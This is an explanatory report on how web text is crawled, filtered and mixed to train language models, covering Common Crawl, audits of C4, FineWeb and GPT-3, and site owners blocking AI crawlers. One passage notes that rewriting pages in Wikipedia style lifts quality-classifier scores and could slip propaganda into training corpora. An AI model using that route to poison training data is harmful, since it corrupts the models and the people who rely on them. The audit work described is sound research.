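The collected pages are also unbalanced by language. In 2022, 46.6% were mainly in English, followed by Russian (5.9%), German (5.6%), Chinese and Japanese (4.7% each), French (4.5%) and Spanish (4.4%). Malayalam, spoken by more than 30 million people in southern India, had 0.02%. Burns (2026), in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*, puts the English share at about 41% by June 2026. These shares come from software that guesses the main language of each HTML page, so they are less reliable for rare languages.

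Some of the English surplus comes from the web itself and some from the crawler. CCBot runs in a data centre in Virginia and sends requests with American English set as the preferred language, so websites with several language versions often return the English one. Distance also matters, because pages on nearby servers arrive sooner. In Nagel's measurements, 100 kibibytes took 0.65 seconds to arrive from .us sites and 1.84 seconds from .cn sites.

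Large social platforms such as Facebook are mostly absent because they block CCBot, and they began doing so long before news publishers did. Facebook still ranks near the top by harmonic centrality, since the score depends on links from other sites. The block also means that CCBot cannot find a page if the only links to it are in Facebook posts. The archive also contains few PDFs or images, and until March 2025 the crawler cut off any page after one mebibyte (the limit is now five).

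Journalists and consultants have nonetheless described language models as trained on nearly the whole internet. Nagel rejects that description and told Baack that the archive holds only a very small share of all web addresses. The director prefers to call the archive an "academic sampling of the web". Neither claims to know how representative it is, since nobody knows how big the web is.

### Whether centrality finds useful pages

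The director's case for the quota assumes that lower-ranked pages are worse. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a study from inside Common Crawl, tested this for AI training. The study scored 3 million pages from a 2024 crawl with ten of the classifiers that developers use to select training text, then simulated a crawler that could fetch only 10% of the pages. Visiting hosts in order of harmonic centrality yielded between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as visiting them at random, depending on the classifier. A crawler with perfect knowledge of each host would have found 4 to 8 times as many.

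Ranking by centrality also narrowed the simulated crawl, which reached 223 top-level domains (endings such as .org or .uk), compared with 422 in random order. The real loss is probably smaller, because the simulation took every page from one host before moving to the next, whereas Common Crawl limits the number of pages it takes from large sites and allots a few to even obscure ones.

Ostendorff then examined the actual crawl and found that, across 5.7 million hosts, the proportion of a host's known pages that Common Crawl had fetched was almost unrelated to their quality (correlation −0.08). Ostendorff estimated that the crawl left out 58 million high-quality pages whose addresses Common Crawl already had. Many were on the sites of national and regional news publishers and in scholarly repositories. Sites ending in .uk accounted for 23% of the missing pages but only 6% of hosts. For this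 estimate, Ostendorff assumed that a host's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones, and did not check whether other months' crawls contain the missing pages.

"Quality" here means a classifier's estimate of how useful a page is for training. One of the ten classifiers, trained on English text, gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts 0.0005, which looks like a flaw in the classifier rather than a real difference in quality. The other classifiers' scores also don't show that Common Crawl favours good hosts.

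Ostendorff proposes fetching three pages from each host, scoring them with classifiers, and crawling deeper only on hosts that score high. In simulations with small budgets, this found up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth. The method would also make the crawl itself more curated. A researcher studying hate speech would probably find less of it in the crawl, and Ostendorff acknowledges that languages and regions the classifiers score badly could lose coverage.

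A training experiment suggests that a model benefits from both well-connected and obscure sites. In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens each from Common Crawl. They sorted hosts mainly by betweenness centrality, which measures how often a host lies on the shortest path between two others. Common Crawl uses a different measure. Text from central hosts improved symbolic and algorithmic reasoning, while text from peripheral hosts improved factual knowledge and common sense. An equal mix averaged 41.4% on 23 tests, a modest gain over the 39.8% for a random sample. Common Crawl had already collected even the peripheral hosts, so the experiment did not test what a model would gain from sites the crawler never reaches.

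### Baack's criticism and the director's view

Baack's main objection is that selecting pages by links is unfair, because it favours sites that are already prominent and makes pages from digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included. He adds that even a complete crawl would not represent everyone, because access to the web is unequal and popularity tends to reflect power. He suggests that Common Crawl invite communities to point out relevant sites, document its biases more openly, and perhaps require AI developers to disclose how they filter its data.

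The director sees Common Crawl's role as protecting the integrity of the collection. He argues that a machine should be able to read any page a person may read, and that anyone who wants to change what a language model does should act "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion".

That is a reasonable answer to people who want Common Crawl to delete offensive pages, because developers can remove them later and researchers who need them still have them. It doesn't address Baack's point about missing communities, because filtering cannot add a page that nobody fetched. Refusing to curate is also less neutral than it sounds, since ranking sites by links is a judgement about which sites matter, even if no person makes it page by page.

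Common Crawl has since moved some way towards Baack's proposal through two projects, though neither changes the ranking by centrality. In December 2024 it launched the Web Languages Project, in which speakers of languages other than English submit addresses for the crawler to start from. In 2025 it asked native speakers to check the submissions. Early in 2026 it released CommonLID, a test of language-detection software for which volunteers labelled more than 350,000 lines of web text in 109 languages. Better detection matters because a page with the wrong language label may end up in no corpus.

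Other additions fit the director's approach. In 2025 Common Crawl began publishing quality and topic labels from GneissWeb, an IBM project, alongside its pages, so that users can filter by the labels or ignore them. It also published a list of the legal opt-out requests it had received from publishers.

### Advice to websites

Common Crawl now also advises site owners on how to get into the archive. Its January 2026 post on search marketing, Common Crawl (2026), describes a free tool that a consultant built to look up a domain's harmonic centrality. The post recommends links from sites near the core of the web, which can raise the score more than dozens of links from isolated sites. Burns, who writes that "if you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model", introduced a free guide in June with five checks that take a marketer about 90 minutes. The guide warns that the companies that deliver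 and protect websites' traffic may block AI crawlers by default without the owner noticing.

The slogan is exaggerated. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta run their own crawlers, a page in the archive still has to pass a developer's filters, and a chatbot with web search can find a page that was never in its training data. The more careful January post notes that the highest-ranked domains are also among those chatbots cite most, but gives genuine authority as the most likely reason and overrepresentation in training data as only a possible one.

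The advice could also make the ranking less useful. If site owners arrange links to raise their centrality, the score will partly measure how much they spend on marketing, and a volunteer-run site in a small language can hardly compete. Common Crawl has also told site owners to publish in English as well as their local language. That may help an individual business, but if many site owners do it, they will add to the English surplus that the Web Languages Project is trying to reduce.

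## 2019 to 2024: filters, data recipes and the audits of them

Because Common Crawl leaves cleaning to its users, AI developers had to decide which of its pages a model should learn from. Between 2019 and 2024 they tried fixed rules, lists of banned words, Reddit votes and trained classifiers. Their papers usually described the method but not the pages it removed, so other researchers audited the datasets to measure what had been removed.

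### C4 and its word list

In 2019, Google built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) from the April Common Crawl snapshot to train a model called T5. Google designed most of the filters to keep ordinary English sentences. They removed lines that had fewer than three words or didn't end in a punctuation mark, and pages that had fewer than five sentences or contained a curly bracket, which usually indicates program code. They also removed pages unless language-detection software assigned at least a 99% probability that the text was English. Another filter removed any page containing even one word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was written to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

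Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, recreated C4 in three versions to see what the rules removed.

| Version | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages before cleaning | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All rules except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| Finished C4 | 365 million | 156 billion |

The word list removed 8% of the pages that had passed the other rules, but those pages held 21% of the tokens. They averaged about 1,400 tokens, over three times the length of the remaining pages, presumably because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word.

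Many of the removed pages were harmless. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of them into 50 clusters by vocabulary, and only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Of the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientations were most strongly associated with removal. In a small sample they read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or not sexual.

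The list also removed 42% of the pages that a statistical model classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classed as White-aligned English. The model had learned these classes from 60 million tweets and census data about the places they came from, so it identifies patterns of vocabulary, not who wrote a page. If people swear more in tweets than on web pages, the model may also treat swearing as a sign of dialect, which would exaggerate the gap.

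Dropping the word list would have added little African American English to C4. Pages classified as African American English make up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and restoring the 42% that the list removed would raise their share to only about 0.11%. Most of the shortage must come from the web itself, the crawl or C4's other rules, unless the classifier, which was trained on tweets, fails to recognise the dialect in longer, edited text.

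The audit also found that the largest single source of the text left in C4 is Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents come from offices that require a language other than English, so many of their English versions are probably machine translations, some made from scanned paper. In a sample of 175,000 web addresses, 51.3% were on servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03%, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. But server location is weak evidence of where authors live, because a Nigerian site may well be hosted in an American data centre.

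Dodge and colleagues then compared the text with the behaviour of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model built on T5. They gave it 294,000 questions that forced a choice between people of two ethnicities, such as which of two women was a bad driver. The answers were biased in favour of Jewish people and against Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was 4.5 points in New York Times articles, and there was none in Al Jazeera's. The sentiment in the corpus matches the bias in the model's answers, but the team had no model trained on different text for comparison, so they could not tell whether the corpus caused the bias.

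### Filtering by resemblance to Wikipedia

Some developers, including those of CC-100, filter pages by perplexity, which measures how badly a small model trained on Wikipedia predicts a page's words. A low score means the page reads like an encyclopaedia.

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, tested whether the method also removes pornography and hate speech. They took 1% of the files in a crawl from late 2020, which left 5.8 million pages after language filtering, and sorted the pages into three equal groups by perplexity. They used a word list and two classifiers, HateSonar and DELIMIT, to find hate speech.

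| Pages flagged | Most like Wikipedia | Least like Wikipedia | All pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more sexual terms | 0.42% | 3.11% | 1.36% |
| Three or more listed hate terms | 6.19% | 8.26% | 6.38% |
| Hate speech, according to DELIMIT | 5.77% | 5.66% | 5.24% |
| Hate speech, according to HateSonar | 3.47% | 5.09% | 4.02% |

The filter removes sexual content fairly well but catches little hate speech. This may be because a racist essay in complete sentences looks more like an encyclopaedia article than a page of pornographic links does.

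The estimate that 4 to 6% of pages contain hate speech is rough. The word list mostly caught slurs, HateSonar also flagged debates about racial supremacy, and DELIMIT often flagged pornography that described violence against ethnic groups. Luccioni and Viviano don't report how often each detector was wrong. A page that quotes slurs to condemn them could count as hateful.

### Reddit votes and the GPT-3 classifier

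For GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI relied on Reddit users to find good pages. Its corpus, WebText, contained pages linked from Reddit posts with a score of at least three from other users' votes. OpenAI never released WebText, but other developers built an open imitation called OpenWebText. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, found that 1% of OpenWebText's 311,000 domains supply 75% of its documents. The BBC, the Guardian and the Washington Post are the three largest sources. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were men and 59% were aged 18 to 29. These figures describe the people who chose the links, who mostly did not write the pages.

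Reddit links could not supply enough text for GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger model of 2020. OpenAI therefore trained a classifier to tell WebText, Wikipedia and books apart from unfiltered Common Crawl pages, and used it to find more pages that resembled the first group. The classifier gives each page a score *s* between 0 and 1. The software then draws a random threshold from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small values and a few large ones, and keeps the page if the threshold is higher than 1 − *s*. With a distribution that starts at zero, the chance of keeping a page is

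$$P(\text{keep}) = (2 - s)^{-\alpha}$$

where *α* sets how strict the filter is. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021), a study of how such filtering can make a model worse if taken too far, used values up to 8. At that setting, a page that scores 0.9 has a 47% chance of staying, a page that scores 0.5 has a 4% chance, and a page that scores 0.1 has a 0.6% chance. The random element lets in a few pages that look nothing like the reference text.

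To find out whose writing scores well, Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the classifier from OpenAI's description, using OpenWebText and the book collection Books3 in place of OpenAI's unreleased text. They applied it to 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, then matched the schools to census data. Articles from larger schools, urban areas, and areas with more graduates and more expensive homes scored higher.

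Each factor has a small effect on its own, but the combined effect is larger. Doubling local home values, for example, is associated with a score one percentage point higher. Suppose one school is in a wholly urban county and another is in a wholly rural one. If the urban school has four times as many students, and its area has four times the home values and a share of graduates 30 percentage points higher, the regression predicts that its articles will score about 12 points higher. Under the formula above, with *α* at 8, a page that scores 0.32 is about 1.7 times as likely to be kept as one that scores 0.20, although both have less than a 2% chance.

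An article's topic mattered more to its score than the school's location. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food, while those using "I" or "you" scored 5 points lower. The location data explain only 14% of the variation between schools, and they describe neighbourhoods rather than the students who wrote the articles. All the newspapers also used the same website template, which the poorest schools may not have had.

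Gururangan and colleagues also compared the scores with other measures of quality. News from unreliable outlets scored about as well as news from reliable ones. In 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, the scores were strongly related to the topic but only weakly to the examiners' grades. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate how good products are scored 67 points higher than those on the comparison topic. Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored lower than prize-winning fiction and non-fiction, and lower than the self-published fiction in another collection. The filter gives high scores to text that resembles a few kinds of prose, whether or not it is true.

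### Which authors the filters remove

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested filters on a much wider sample than school newspapers, which are an unusual kind of text. They found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with a page describing their creators, and used software to extract occupations, interests and locations from these descriptions. Then they took one other page from each site and ran ten filters on it. For the filters that produce a score, they checked whose pages scored in the top and bottom tenths. If a filter treated an occupation neutrally, 10% of that occupation's pages would fall in each.

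| Classifier's model of good text | Role with the most pages in the top tenth | Role with the most pages in the bottom tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Pages linked from Reddit | Game developer (43%) | Home inspector (31%) |
| Wikipedia | Laureate (35%) | Wedding planner (21%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondent (32%) | Quilter (25%) |
| Wikipedia, Reddit links and books | Correspondent (38%) | Home inspector (33%) |

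These classifiers largely sort pages by topic, so an occupation's score depends on the topics its pages cover. A home inspector's page may be well written, but Reddit users and Wikipedia editors have little reason to link to it. People in more prestigious occupations scored slightly higher. Individuals scored higher than organisations under nearly every filter, although Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. Business pages tend to be short and repetitive.

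CLD2, a popular language detector, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, even though every page in the sample had already passed one test for English. Some of these pages showed an English text beside its translation, and CLD2 classifies only the page as a whole. Others contained names of people, places or products that it misidentified as another language. Asian pages still scored lowest among pages on the same topic.

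The percentages don't measure how much of a real corpus comes from any occupation. Developers apply several filters in a row and choose their own cut-offs, whereas Lucy and colleagues tested each filter alone. Their data also leave out websites that don't describe their creators. The team notes that exclusion may suit authors who never wanted their work in a training corpus.

### GPT-3's recipe

After filtering, OpenAI had to decide how heavily to use each source. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, gives the amount of text in each source, its weight in the training mixture and the number of passes the model made through it while training on 300 billion tokens. The third column below is calculated from the second.

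| Source | Tokens available | Share of available text | Mixture weight | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (Reddit links) | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

Common Crawl supplied about 60% of the text GPT-3 was trained on. Baack puts its share of GPT-3's tokens at more than 80%, which is correct for the text OpenAI had available.

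Wikipedia made up 0.6% of the available tokens but 3% of the training mix, five times its proportional share. The number of passes gives a slightly higher ratio because of rounding. With proportional sampling, training on 300 billion tokens out of 499 billion would pass over every source 0.6 times, and Wikipedia's 3.4 passes are 5.7 times that. An average Wikipedia token appeared in training almost eight times as often as an average Common Crawl token, but the model still trained on about twenty times as much text from Common Crawl as from Wikipedia.

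The figures for WebText2 are less consistent. A 22% weight implies 3.5 passes over its 19 billion tokens, but the paper reports 2.9. On either figure, Reddit votes had a very large influence on GPT-3. They directly determined which pages entered WebText2 and, through the classifier, helped determine which Common Crawl pages were kept. These two sources make up about 82% of the mix.

OpenAI accepted some repetition in exchange for what it considered better text, and other companies made similar trade-offs. *GLaM* (2021) reports that Google gave Wikipedia a weight of 6%, twice its weight in GPT-3, although Google set the weights partly to avoid over-sampling small sources. For Gopher, DeepMind tried seven mixtures and chose one with 28.5% books, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021). It compared them on tests that included passages from novels and Wikipedia articles, which probably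 favoured a literary mixture. Olmo 3's developers used different tests and chose a mixture with less than one full pass through Wikipedia.

### Books from file-sharing sites

Developers got novels that were on sale in bookshops by using copies that other people had made without permission. The five decisions described earlier shouldn't bring such books into a training corpus, because publishers don't post them openly for crawlers to fetch.

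Books3, the best-documented case, is a copy of the contents of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site, that a developer named Shawn Presser released in 2020. Gao and colleagues included it in The Pile because books teach a model to handle long passages and tell coherent stories. Gururangan and colleagues trace the collection to a file with hundreds of thousands of copyrighted e-books. Neither robots.txt nor licensing terms affected the collection, because nobody crawled the publishers' sites or asked the authors for a licence.

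Large companies used the collection as well. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), which describes a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, reports that Books3 had a weight of 14.3% and that training made about one and a half passes over its 25.7 billion tokens. GPT-3's two book collections had a combined weight of 16%, but OpenAI described them only as "internet-based books corpora". *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that OpenAI never released them, so outsiders cannot tell from the GPT-3 paper which books they contained or where the copies came from.

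Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found in *What's In My Big Data?* that the longest document in The Pile is an encyclopaedia of the social sciences from Books3. It has 28 million tokens, as many as about 67,000 average C4 pages. The encyclopaedia is also the longest document in RedPajama, an open corpus that imitates the training data of Meta's first Llama model.

Books3 may not remedy the narrowness of Reddit links. In a preliminary look, Gururangan and colleagues found that its most common authors are American and British, especially writers of romance, mysteries and children's books. They give no full count by nationality or genre.

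### Duplicates, personal data and test questions

Elazar and colleagues ran the same sixteen analyses on ten corpora, including C4, The Pile and RedPajama. Earlier audits had mostly examined one corpus each, using methods too different for their results to be compared.

"What's In My Big Data?" counted two documents as duplicates if their text was identical. About half of RedPajama's documents had at least one exact copy elsewhere in the corpus, as did more than 60% of The Pile's, where the developers had repeated some sources on purpose. In OSCAR, a filtered version of Common Crawl, one message telling visitors to register before logging in appeared 1.8 million times. C4 had no exact duplicates, but the method misses near-copies. The team noticed C4 documents of suspiciously similar length and found groups of pages made from a template, such as a phone-lookup site's pages that differed only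 in the number.

The team also searched for personal data. They estimated that C4 contains 7.6 million email addresses and that mC4-en, a much larger related dataset, contains 201 million. Their estimate of 4 billion phone numbers in mC4-en is less reliable, because only about two thirds of the matches they checked by hand were phone numbers.

Contamination matters most for measuring progress. If a test's questions are in the corpus, a model can score well from memory. OpenAI tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Elazar and colleagues looked for 82 test sets in four corpora. They found little or nothing for 67 of them, but RedPajama contained more than half of the questions in eight of the others, and all of COPA, a test of cause and effect. They counted a question as present if all its parts appeared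 somewhere in one document, even if the document had nothing to do with the test, so these are upper limits for exact matches. The search would miss paraphrased questions, and it doesn't measure the effect on a model's score, which depends on whether the model remembers what it read.

Such a search requires access to the corpus. For *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024), 23 contributors pooled the evidence they could find about models and corpora, collecting 566 entries on 91 contaminated sources.

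### FineWeb and scores from an AI model

In 2024 the AI company Hugging Face released FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) explain that they chose FineWeb's filters by training more than 70 small models on differently processed text and comparing the models' scores on eight standard tests.

These experiments showed which of C4's rules were worth keeping. Deleting lines without final punctuation helped the most of any single rule on one of the tests, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. The other rules together did better than that rule alone and removed only about 7%. FineWeb therefore uses the other rules, plus a milder punctuation rule that drops a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. It screens out adult sites by their addresses and doesn't apply C4's word list to the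 text.

Penedo and colleagues also found that removing more duplicates can make a corpus worse. They first worked backwards from the newest snapshot, deleting any text that also appeared in a later one. This left a tenth of the text in a snapshot from 2013, and a model trained on that tenth did worse than one trained on the deleted text. Useful pages had stayed online and turned up in later crawls, while much of what was left was advertisements and lists of keywords. The finished corpus removes duplicates only within each snapshot, so a page that Common Crawl has copied for years can appear many times and in effect get extra weight.

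FineWeb-Edu, released at the same time, is a selection of 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb. The team used Meta's Llama 3 to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with school-level knowledge as the standard so that highly technical papers would not always score highest. Running Llama 3 on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they trained a small classifier to predict its ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3. A model trained on the selection scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for a model trained on FineWeb.

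The gains came with a change in subject matter. FineWeb-Edu has more text on education and history than FineWeb and less on business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on it were better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, while models trained on FineWeb were generally better at predicting Reddit posts, the forum 4chan and tweets in African American English. So a filter for educational value reduces a model's exposure to both abusive forums and an ordinary dialect, and the test scores don't measure either effect.

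A later audit suggests that both style and substance affect the scores these filters give. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information unchanged. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49. The averages for two Nemotron-CC classifiers from Nvidia rose more, by about 0.4. Depending on the classifier, 5 to 7% of the pages moved from a failing score to a passing one, which is a lot for a filter that keeps only about a tenth of the text. Someone could use the same kind of rewriting to get propaganda into training corpora.

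Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked students to rate 100 pages by the original instructions, and the students' scores were 0.77 points lower on average than a Llama model's. But these were the pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the typical gap may be smaller. A higher score isn't always a mistake, because a rewritten page may be clearer and less cluttered. The audit didn't include training models to find out whether the newly admitted pages help or hurt.

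The method has nevertheless spread, including to other languages. The developers of *Fanar*, an Arabic-centred model, used FineWeb-Edu's rating instructions to select Arabic pages and kept about 20%. *Fanar* (2025) also shows a good Arabic article that one of C4's rules would have rejected. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) tested small models on text in English and twenty other languages. Even a classifier trained only on English examples selected better training text than the unfiltered baseline. This saves a great deal of work for languages with few labelled pages, but it also applies one idea of good writing across languages, and a higher test score can't show which local genres the filter removed.

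Developers also reuse the finished corpora, so the same preferences turn up in many models. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* compares the sources of seven models and finds that four overlap with DCLM, another corpus that a classifier selected from Common Crawl. FineWeb-Edu was still in use in September 2026, when *NeoMME*, a paper on a model that processes text and images, listed it with a sampling weight of 16.8%.

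### The end of disclosure

The best open corpora now come with much better records than C4 or WebText did. Hugging Face published FineWeb's code and the models from its experiments along with the text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus of openly licensed and public-domain works, listing the size of each source and how often training repeats it. To judge the quality of each source, the corpus's developers trained a separate model on 28 billion tokens from it, and found that the largest sources were often not the best. They repeated arXiv papers six times and used only a quarter of the Biodiversity Heritage Library. The test may have underrated small sources, since training would have had to repeat the arXiv abstracts more than 40 times to reach 28 billion tokens.

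Leading AI companies became more secretive about their training data. OpenAI had published GPT-3's data sources and how heavily it weighted each one. By 2023, as Elazar and colleagues note, the developers of GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 were saying little about the sources, size or contents of their training data. Baack found no information about the data for GPT-4 or Meta's Llama 2. Penedo and colleagues say very little is known about the data for Llama 3 and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, and report that companies often treat their filtering methods as trade secrets. Anyone can download Llama 3 and Mixtral, but not the text they were trained on. This secrecy also affects open corpora such as FineWeb-Edu, whose filter imitates the judgements of Llama 3, because outsiders can't examine the text that shaped those judgements.

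None of the audits above could be repeated on such a model. Dodge and colleagues needed C4 both with and without the word list to calculate how much of each dialect the list removed. Gururangan and colleagues could rebuild GPT-3's classifier because OpenAI had described it. Elazar and colleagues needed the full text to count duplicates and find test questions. Without the mixture weights, even a complete list of sources would not show how much of each the model was trained on.

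Questioning the model reveals little about what it was trained on or why a page was left out. If it can recite a long passage from the local newspaper's flood report, its training data almost certainly included a copy, though perhaps from another site. If it can't, the newspaper still doesn't know whether the company respected its robots.txt file, filtered the report out, or trained on it once without the model retaining the text. With FineWeb, by contrast, the newspaper can search the corpus for the report and, if it is missing, run the published code on the page to see which rule removed it.

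## From 2023: which websites refuse AI crawlers

Website owners can rarely find out whether a company has trained a model on their pages, but since 2023 they have been able to refuse in advance. That August, OpenAI announced that its new crawler, GPTBot, would follow robots.txt, so an owner could block it with two lines of text. The change came too late to affect existing models. OpenAI had launched GPT-4 in March using data it already held, as ITPro's *OpenAI quietly unveils GPTBot dedicated web crawler* pointed out. Owners had been able to block Common Crawl's CCBot in the same way for years, but few did before AI training became a public issue.

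Website owners can now refuse some uses of their pages and allow others. OpenAI says they can disallow GPTBot to keep their content out of training and still allow OAI-SearchBot, which collects pages for search results. A third crawler, ChatGPT-User, fetches pages while ChatGPT is answering someone's question. Google and Apple each use one crawler for both search and training. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2024) explains that owners who want to refuse training but stay in those companies' search results have to list a special name, Google-Extended or Applebot-Extended, which no actual crawler uses.

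### How fast refusals spread

Longpre and colleagues measured how much training text these refusals affected. They took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens to each of three corpora (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma), which gave 3,950 distinct domains. They also sampled 10,000 domains at random from those that appear in all three. They used the Internet Archive's monthly copies to reconstruct each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from 2016 to April 2024. They counted a domain as restricted if it fully barred a crawler run by at least one of a group of AI companies and web archives.

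In mid-2023, about 1% of the corpora's tokens came from restricted domains. By April 2024, the share was over 5% for C4 and over 28% for C4's largest and most actively maintained sources. Among the 2,000 largest domains, 26.5% had a restrictive robots.txt file, compared with 3.4% of the random sample. News sites changed the most, with nearly 45% of the tokens from large news sites restricted, up from 3% a year earlier.

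Website owners barred some crawlers more often than others. Sites that barred OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens from C4's largest sources, compared with 13.3% for sites that barred Anthropic or Common Crawl and 4.1% for those that barred Meta. Some of this difference may be deliberate, but an owner also has to know that a crawler exists and what it is called. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5% of websites barred "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic says it doesn't use, without barring its real crawler, ClaudeBot.

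Some sites also bar the Internet Archive. Sites with 3.2% of the tokens from C4's largest sources barred its crawlers, three times the figure for Google's search crawler. About a third of the sites that barred at least one of the other organisations also barred the Archive, probably because AI companies can copy pages from an archive without visiting the original site. News sites probably account for many of these blocks, since they impose so many of the restrictions on AI crawlers. The blocks harm people who use the Archive for other purposes, including researchers. Longpre and colleagues could reconstruct eight years of crawling rules only because the Archive had kept them.

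Terms of service restrict much more text than robots.txt does. Longpre and colleagues estimate that they restrict 45% of C4, though the margin of error in their detailed estimate is about 15 percentage points either way. Many of the terms they counted forbid crawling in general and don't mention AI. Crawlers mostly ignore terms of service, which are written for people. A later study of five European countries, described below, counted only terms that expressly refuse data mining or AI training, and found them on fewer than 0.1% of sites. Both results can be right, because Longpre and colleagues used a broader definition and gave more weight to sites with more text.

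Longpre and colleagues forecast that another 2 to 4% of the corpora's tokens would become restricted by April 2025. Liu and colleagues, who followed 40,455 consistently popular sites until October 2024, found that refusals surged and then grew much more slowly. Among the very largest sites, refusals fell slightly at the end. In all, 484 sites dropped their rules against GPTBot, many of them owned by publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI. Another 79 expressly allowed GPTBot. According to figures from the internet company Cloudflare, cited in *terms.txt* (2026), GPTBot is the AI crawler that sites most often bar and also the one they most often expressly allow.

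Liu and colleagues also estimate that an earlier audit, apparently that of Longpre and colleagues, used software, since corrected, that misread about 10% of robots.txt files, often by overlooking restrictions. Such errors would make the early figures slightly too low but would not create the sharp rise after August 2023.

### News outlets by leaning and accuracy

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that 10.6% of the million most visited websites completely barred GPTBot by late 2025. Among the top thousand, 25.2% did. The rate was over 14% for news and entertainment sites, 9% for education sites and 4% for shops, which have more reason to want chatbots to know about their products.

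Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then looked at 3,668 news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent rating organisation, had assessed for political leaning and accuracy. Of the neutral outlets, 58% barred GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning ones and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% barred it, compared with 3.7% of those rated low.

These are one organisation's judgements, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also used a measure based on readers. Earlier researchers had matched half a million Twitter accounts to US voter records and scored websites by whether Democrats or Republicans shared their links. Among the 15,200 sites with scores, 18.5% of those with a politically balanced audience barred GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those with a strongly Democratic audience and 7.0% with a strongly Republican one. By this measure, sites in the middle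 still refuse more often, but the difference between left and right disappears. The gap between the middle and the extremes is also new, since in September 2022 about 3% of both balanced and partisan sites barred CCBot.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) uses ratings from the same organisation to compare 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, which are rated low for both accuracy and credibility. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites barred at least one of the 63 AI crawlers checked, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Misinformation sites are also less likely to have the file. Among all working sites, about 58% of the reputable sites and 7% of the misinformation sites barred at least one of these crawlers.

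The two groups moved apart quickly after GPTBot's launch. The table shows the percentage of sites that barred each crawler completely.

| | Reputable, GPTBot | Reputable, CCBot | Misinformation, GPTBot | Misinformation, CCBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 16.3% | 4.8% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| January 2024 | 45.1% | 32.8% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| September 2024 | 52.4% | 42.9% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| May 2025 | 52.5% | 48.3% | 4.8% | 3.1% |

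Refusals of GPTBot levelled off in 2024, while refusals of CCBot kept rising until nearly half of the reputable sites refused it. Developers who rely on Common Crawl therefore lost access to these sites somewhat later than OpenAI did.

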